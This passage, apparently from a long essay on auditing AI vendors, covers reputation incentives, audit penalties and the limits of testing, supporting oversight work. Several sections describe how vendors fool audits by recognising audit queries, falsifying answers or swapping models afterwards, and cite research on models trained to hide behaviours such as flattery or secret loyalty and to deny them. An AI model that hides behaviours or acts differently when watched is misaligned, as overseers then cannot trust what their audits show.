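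A vendor that continues to lapse can't keep its good reputation forever. Each lapse slightly raises the number of flags, and over enough audits its record stops looking like an honest vendor's. Cripps and colleagues prove that customers almost surely learn the truth in the end. The earlier result still holds because it concerns what a reputation is worth at the start to a vendor patient enough to build one. Mailath explains that a vendor could imitate an honest one indefinitely, but does better by sometimes lapsing and losing some of its reputation.

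Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation keeps working only if something renews customers' doubts. In several models they cite, the vendor's type can change over time. A real company might change in this way after getting a new owner or new management, or after a sudden shortage of money. Customers who remember that such changes happen would never become 99.9% sure of a vendor. If their confidence stopped at 95%, one flag would lower it to 58%, so the vendor would have good reason to avoid one. Overseers can help renew customers' doubts by rating vendors only on recent audits, or by starting a new record when a vendor changes hands.

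### Punishment that falls on honest vendors

When evidence is noisy, any penalty that deters cheats will sometimes hit an honest vendor. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows this for cartels, in which firms agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm is tempted to produce more in secret, and the others see only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. In the model, whenever the market price drops below an agreed trigger price, all the firms go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then resume the cartel.

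In equilibrium nobody cheats, because the profit from extra output exactly balances the added risk of setting off a price war. Price wars still happen when demand is low, and every firm joins in even though it knows the others haven't cheated. If the firms excused each other, the threat of a price war would disappear and cheating would be profitable.

Customers face the same choice. A single flag means only about a 22% chance that the vendor is defecting, which is too low to justify leaving, but if flags never have consequences, audits won't deter defection. One answer is for both sides to agree in advance on a modest, automatic consequence, such as a credit on the next bill, so that the customer doesn't have to accuse the vendor of anything.

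Suppose the customer audits every month. Let *f* be the chance that an honest vendor has to pay the credit and *d* the chance that a defecting one does. To make defecting unprofitable, the credit must be at least *k*/(*d* − *f*). At that minimum, false alarms cost an honest vendor *kf*/(*d* − *f*) a month on average. The table uses the 10% substitution, where *k* is $4,000, and assumes that errors in separate audits are independent.

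| When the vendor owes the credit | Honest vendor pays | Defecting vendor pays | Credit needed | Average monthly cost to an honest vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two audits fails | 9.8% of months | 90% | $4,960 | $484 |
| A single audit fails | 5% | 69% | $6,250 | $313 |
| Two audits out of two fail | 0.25% | 48% | $8,450 | $21 |
| Three audits out of three fail | 0.01% | 33% | $12,180 | $1.50 |

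A trigger that is hard to set off and carries a heavy penalty does much better than one that is easy to set off and carries a light penalty. The economist David Pearce drew the same lesson for cartels in 1992, in a passage that *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes. If the firms widen the range of prices that sets off a punishment and soften the punishment, they become worse at telling good behaviour from bad. Mailath's firm has the same problem. When customers know its type but see its effort only through noise, the most it can earn falls from 2 to 2 − *f*/(*d* − *f*).

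If the customer audits less often but raises the credit to match, such as auditing one month in ten with a credit ten times as large, honest vendors pay the same on average. The customer saves nine audits, but only a more accurate test reduces what honest vendors pay.

A vendor that fails every audit because of an undisclosed system prompt would owe $8,450 every month. It could stop this by disclosing the prompt, which the customer would want anyway.

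People may also punish for longer than the theory recommends. A laboratory test of the cartel model, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, found that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. A customer who leaves over one bad result may never come back, whatever a second audit finds. A credit written into the contract at least sets the size of the penalty before anyone is angry.

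### Sharing what audits find

The penalty grows if other customers hear about a failed audit. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers like the one in the running example and sends 10% of their requests to the cheap model. The vendor saves $400,000 a month and puts $60 million of future profit at risk.

If customers don't share their audit results, each has to audit in about 1% of months, or about one audit a month in total. If they share results and a tenth of them leave when one audit catches the vendor, one audit every ten months is enough for the whole group. A vendor could still avoid being caught by cheating only the customers it thinks least likely to audit, so the audits should rotate among all kinds of account.

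Pooling also makes each audit stronger. A customer with only 40 suitable requests a month has too few for the odd-answer count to detect much, but ten such customers have 400 between them. At that size, the test's power against 10% substitution was 0.93 for long Qwen answers. A $500 audit isn't worth the money for a very small customer, but 100 such customers could pay $5 each. Each will be tempted to let the others pay, which is a reason to have an overseer or a subscription service run the audits.

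Test results have to name the vendors for reputation to punish the ones that cheat. Klein and Leffler note that if customers can't tell which firm sold them a bad product, they blame the whole industry, and the firm that cheated bears only a fraction of the loss. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues fully named the relays they tested, so a reader who stops using relays after reading either study punishes the honest ones as much as the dishonest ones.

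An auditor needs to be surer of a result the more people it will reach. If a tenth of an honest vendor's customers left after one false alarm, the vendor would lose $6 million, so the auditor should keep a first flag private until a second test confirms it.

Secret settlements undo the benefit of sharing audit results. Suppose the vendor with 100 customers would lose $6 million if one customer published its audit. The vendor will pay that customer $200,000 to keep quiet, and the customer will probably accept, since it overpaid by only $96,000 in the past year. The other 99 customers then learn nothing. Even if the vendor had to settle with a new customer every month, it would still be $200,000 a month better off.

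A vendor whose contract bans customers from publishing tests can hide failures without paying for a settlement. In the inspection model of Varas and colleagues, a regulator never gains by withholding results, because that weakens the company's incentive to make an effort. An overseer could let settlements hide the amount paid but not the test result. Customers could also insist on the right to report a failed audit to a regulator or a shared register, whatever else they sign.

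### Whether customers actually leave

Publishing audits deters a vendor only if enough customers react. If a public institute tests every vendor at two random times a year, and each test has a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution, a vendor making that substitution has an 11.5% chance of being exposed each month. The vendor does better by staying honest if about 6% of its customers would leave for good after exposure. To deter full substitution, about 40% would have to leave, even if the test always detected it.

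The best-known evidence on public grades comes from Los Angeles County, which began grading restaurants in 1998 and had them post the grade where customers could see it. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Varas and colleagues cite the study as evidence that random inspections improve hygiene. Jin and Leslie also found that fewer people were hospitalised with food poisoning, but later work cast doubt on that finding. Using more data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found in 2019 the same apparent improvement in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced had made the later years look better.

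Public grades can also encourage cheating on the test. Varas and colleagues mention research that found some evidence that a Texas school testing programme harmed pupils, especially low-achieving and minority ones.

Online marketplaces provide more direct evidence that buyers react. In a 2010 study of eBay, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a seller's weekly sales went from growing by about 5% to shrinking by about 8% after its first negative review. Later negative reviews came faster and had much less effect. Sellers also collected more negative reviews than usual just before they left the site, as one would expect if people stop caring about a reputation they are about to abandon. However, a company that has built its software around one AI model can't switch vendors as quickly as a disappointed eBay buyer can switch sellers.

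Nobody appears to have published a count of the customers an AI vendor lost after an audit exposed it. The visible consequences of the Llama 4 episode were a change in LMArena's rules and, by LeCun's account, trouble inside Meta. The lawsuits over Claude Code show that some subscribers minded the decline, but not how many cancelled. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed, for unknown reasons, by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their results.

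A marketplace that sells the same model from several suppliers could measure the response fairly easily by comparing how traffic changed after publication for the flagged supplier and for suppliers that passed. Until someone does this, a customer would be unwise to assume that a vendor fears bad publicity more than losing that customer's account.

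## What no audit can show

Bad publicity can punish a vendor only after somebody has found a defection. Some defections are too rare for an affordable audit to find, and others leave no trace in the answers. An auditor also learns little about a vendor that recognises the audit or changes its model afterwards.

### Rare defections

Suppose an auditor checks *n* requests at random, the vendor recognises none of the checks, and they all come back clean. If the vendor defects on a share *p* of requests, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the vendor defects on no more than about that share of requests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who might conclude that a procedure is safe because they have not yet seen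 a disastrous complication.

The last column of the table uses the running example, in which substituting every request would save the vendor $40,000 a month.

| Clean checks | Highest plausible rate of defection | What the vendor could still be saving each month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | $4,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $40 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one request in 10,000 | $4 |

The rule works only if each check gives a definite verdict on one request. The statistical tests for substitution judge a whole batch, so passing an audit of 200 requests does not show that a vendor defects on less than 1.5% of requests. In the running example, 31% of vendors that substitute on 10% of requests would pass. When an auditor can judge single answers, the problem is false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, 30,000 checks would flag about 300 honest answers, and three genuine defections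 would be lost among them.

The checks must also be independent. During Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, users who reached the wrong server tended to stay on it, so an auditor sending a thousand requests from one account could have learned little more than from a single request. To show that a fault of that kind affects fewer than 1% of accounts, an auditor needs clean results from about 300 accounts.

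Rare cheating saves a vendor little computing, as the last column shows, but a rare failure can still matter a great deal if it involves a dangerous request. An auditor who can guess where the failures are can find them with far fewer tests. Suppose very long requests make up 1% of traffic and a vendor skips a safety check on one in a hundred of them. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, but testing 300 very long requests would probably reveal the problem.

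### Audits that the vendor always recognises

A vendor that recognises every audit can pass as often as an honest vendor, so no number of clean results should change anyone's opinion of it.

Something close to this seems to have happened to regulators in Japan. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms, which regulators can search for scams. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation described in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements that came up. This was cheaper than vetting every advertiser, and it made the library look cleaner to the people most likely to check it.

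Unlike a customer, a regulator has no past requests of its own to sample, but it can ask customers for theirs. In the Japanese case, the regulator could have collected advertisements that ordinary users had already seen, which Meta could no longer have removed from the evidence.

### Closed models have no outside reference

With a closed model, outsiders can check a relay against the developer but have nothing to check the developer against.

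Fang and colleagues compare relays with the developer's official endpoint, which they assume the relay can't control. This is enough to check a relay, but it doesn't show which weights the endpoint is running. If the developer quietly moved to a cheaper model, honest relays would pass on its answers and still match the reference.

When the vendor is the model's own developer, outsiders can test only whether the model is consistent over time and between accounts. Those tests would not expose a developer that has served everyone a cheaper version since launch day. Part of the difficulty is that a closed model's name refers to whatever the developer chooses to sell under it. Outsiders can partly check the model by rerunning the developer's published tests, because the scores tie the name to a level of performance.

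A developer can publish a hash of the weights when it releases a model, but customers still need something like hardware attestation to show that the matching file answered their requests. The hash also doesn't measure how good or safe the model is. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) discusses cryptographic certificates that bind a developer to a model and its training data while an auditor checks some property of the model. The auditor still checks that property on a finite sample, which may not reflect how the model behaves in general.

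A developer could also deposit a copy of each release with a trusted institution. The institution could rerun the published tests on the copy to confirm that it is the model the developer advertised, then use it as the reference for checking customers' complaints. Auditors could also use the tests that need the model's weights, which are much better at detecting partial substitution.

The obvious objection is that the weights of a leading model are valuable, and each extra copy is another one that could be stolen. One compromise is what Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. The developer could keep the deposited version on its own premises under the institution's seal. That lowers the risk of theft, but the institution then has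 to trust the seal. I would accept that for most commercial promises, because a developer that broke the seal would find it hard to claim it was an accident.

### Defections that leave no trace in the answers

A vendor that keeps customer data in breach of its contract can give the same answers as one that deletes it. A customer can plant a made-up fact in its requests and check whether a later model knows it. If the model does, that is good evidence of misuse, but if it doesn't, the customer has learned little, because models don't memorise everything they train on and the vendor may have used the data for something else.

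Neglected safety work is just as hard to detect. Suppose two vendors release identical models, one after three months of safety testing and the other after three days. Every test of the models will give the same results. The second vendor was lucky that there was nothing to find, but its customers still didn't get the care they were promised, and it may not be lucky next time. Only dated records and accounts from the people who did the work can show the difference.

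Even when a choice affects what users see, outsiders may not be able to work out what the company did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. Facebook's own data scientists did not discover until 2019 that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021, although billions of people had seen the results.

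Audits are least able to detect hidden behaviour that nothing has yet triggered. Theorists have shown that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will find. Casper and colleagues also cite practical evidence that tests using only questions and answers are unreliable at detecting planted behaviour.

### When the model can change after the audit

The most formal research on models that change after an audit is about fairness. Researchers usually consider a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measure *demographic parity* by the difference between two groups' approval rates. If a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 10 percentage points.

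*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), by Yan and Zhang, examines what an audit can guarantee if the company later replaces its model. The new model must give the same answers to the questions the auditor asked, because the auditor could ask them again, but it can differ everywhere else. An audit is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if the gap of every such replacement is within ε of the auditor's estimate.

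Clever questions might seem to help, because each answer could reveal something about the others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that they don't help if the company's type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions. In that case, no way of choosing questions beats picking them at random in the right proportions from each group. The range of gaps that the company could move to is

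2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

where 2 is the widest possible range, from −1 to 1. An auditor who checks 10% of each group therefore leaves a range of 1.8. Godinot and colleagues show that a similar limit holds for models that can fit any moderately sized set of answers and still be accurate elsewhere. In their experiments, simple linear models were much harder to manipulate than decision trees on the larger sets of data.

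In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much unfairness can return. Let *N* be the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, *B* the number of decisions the auditor checks, and *s* the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses which decisions to check, the company can widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*)/*s*.

Take the model with approval rates of 60% and 50%, and suppose that each group has 1,000 people.

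1. To widen the gap, the company could approve the 400 people it rejected in the first group and reject the 500 it approved in the second, so *N* is 900.
2. If the auditor checks 300 of exactly those people, the company can still reverse 600 decisions. The gap grows by 60 points, from 10 to 70.
3. If the auditor checks 300 people at random instead, only about 135 of them will be among the 900. The company can then reverse about 765 decisions and widen the gap to about 86 points.

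These results assume the worst case, in which the company can choose any decisions outside the audit and wants to be as unfair as possible, which would be unusual for a lender. When Verma and colleagues tried this with ordinary models, the gap consistently grew by less than the worst-case bound. The theorems also cover only a single audit. If the company has to expect new random questions next month, a model that is fair only on last month's questions will probably fail. The results are therefore a strong argument against one-off certificates, but a weaker one against continuing covert audits.

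The theorems apply only loosely to language models, because the theorems deal with yes-or-no decisions and a company that must repeat the answers it gave during the audit. A language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, so a vendor that changes its model has more freedom than the company in the theorems.

### When the company lies during the audit

The results above assume that the company answers the auditor with its real model. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider a company that recognises every audit question and sends false answers. An auditor can catch it by knowing what honest answers should look like. For example, a moderation model that suddenly lets through obviously abusive posts is probably not the one users get.

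If the company knows what the auditor expects, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The auditor must consider at least one fair model plausible, since otherwise it could condemn the company without an audit, so the company can give that model's answers. Comparing the answers with a public dataset therefore doesn't protect the auditor. Data that the auditor has collected and kept private can help, but how much depends on how accurate the company's real model is and how much error the auditor tolerates.

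Godinot and colleagues calculate that a company answering 400 questions, split evenly between two groups, can hide a one-point gap in approval rates by changing two answers. Each false answer moves one group's rate by half a point.

They propose making the company answer many more questions, say 2,000, before the auditor reads 400 of the answers. A cryptographic method called *private information retrieval* lets the auditor read them without the company learning which ones were chosen. To be confident of passing, the company must falsify answers across the whole set. By the paper's formula, 220 false answers would be enough to hide the one-point gap and pass at least 95% of the time. The formula is conservative, so fewer would probably be enough.

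Falsifying more answers makes the company easier to catch if the auditor knows some of the true answers, for instance from covert requests to the public service. Suppose the auditor has five such answers, and the company has an 80% chance of failing to spot each one. The chance that at least one exposes a lie is 2% if the company falsifies 2 of 400 answers, and about 37% if it falsifies 220 of 2,000. In tests on real data, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance stayed very small when one group made up only 8% of the data.

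The method needs the company's cooperation and can't force the company to answer with its real model. A company that substitutes another model has to tell a larger lie, but auditors still need covert requests to expose it.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies a setting in which a company tells the auditor what updates it may make, so that the auditor can identify which ones would preserve the audited property. An honest vendor might then not need a full audit after every update, but this approach does not cover updates that the vendor does not disclose.

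### Whether access to the answers is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send questions and read answers can't audit an AI system rigorously. There are too many possible questions, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. They also can't examine parts of the system separately, so a dangerous model behind a good filter looks safe until somebody gets past the filter. Auditors with the model's weights can search for failures more efficiently and retrain the model to check for hidden abilities. The company's documents, data and internal test results can show them where to look. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, and to get more access when the stakes are higher.

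*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need to be able to query the finished model, because its training data, training methods and design don't determine how it will behave. Querying exposes few trade secrets, works on any model design, and lets auditors test situations that haven't come up yet. The paper calls this access the necessary minimum and accepts that auditors often need more. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the vendor serves auditors and customers the same system.

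One experiment complicates the case for examining a model's internal calculations. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, several of them from Anthropic, trained 56 versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used only questions and answers, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal calculations helped with some versions, but none did as well overall.

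A customer's access may still be insufficient. The best tool had a second model write many pieces of text for the target to continue without the usual chat format, which ordinary chat services don't allow. The tool did best on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and it lost much of its advantage on the versions that were hardest to audit. The investigator also had no company records, so the experiment didn't test whether they would help.

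If a vendor behaves differently when watched, the kind of access an auditor has matters less than whether it is examining the model customers get. A team could study weights on the vendor's premises for a month, understand them thoroughly, and still not know whether customers get the same ones. Covert requests can show that, but not why the vendor trained the model as it did or what it left untested. An overseer needs both covert requests and the vendor's records. If it can get only one, the choice should depend on which promise it is checking. I would choose covert requests to check for model substitution and the records to check safety work.

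### Where deterrence fails

An auditor doesn't have to catch every defection, because a vendor will keep its promise if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from defecting. In the running example, an audit in 1% of months was enough, even with a 31% chance of missing the defection. Deterrence therefore resolves much of the worry about imperfect tests, but audits can't deter defections they can't detect, which only insiders or inspectors might expose. Deterrence also fails in three other situations, even when detection is likely.

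A large one-time gain can make defection profitable even if the vendor is certain to be caught. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers like the one in the running example and would lose $60 million of future profit if they all left. If using their confidential data would let it build a product worth $100 million, it would still come out $40 million ahead. An extra fine of €15 million, the EU AI Act's maximum for a developer of this size, would not make the misuse unprofitable. A company about to be sold or go bankrupt has even less to lose. Customers can protect themselves by withholding the data or requiring a deposit larger than the possible gain.

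No penalty can cover a harm larger than the vendor's worth, because a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a vendor $10 million and creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $50 billion. The expected harm to society is $50 million, five times the savings. But if the vendor is worth $5 billion, its own expected loss is at most $5 million, so it profits by skipping. More audits after release don't help much, since the vendor already expects to be ruined if the disaster happens. An overseer has to check the safeguard beforehand and be able to stop the release.

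*The vendor is too important to drop.* If a hospital or government department has built its systems around one vendor, leaving may hurt it more than the defection does, and the vendor knows this. In the running example, even a perfect monthly audit won't deter full substitution if the chance that the customer would leave after catching the vendor is below about 7%. Contract credits and regulatory fines still work here, because the vendor has to pay them even if the customer stays. The customer can also give a tenth of its work to a second supplier, which costs something every month but makes a threat to move the rest believable.
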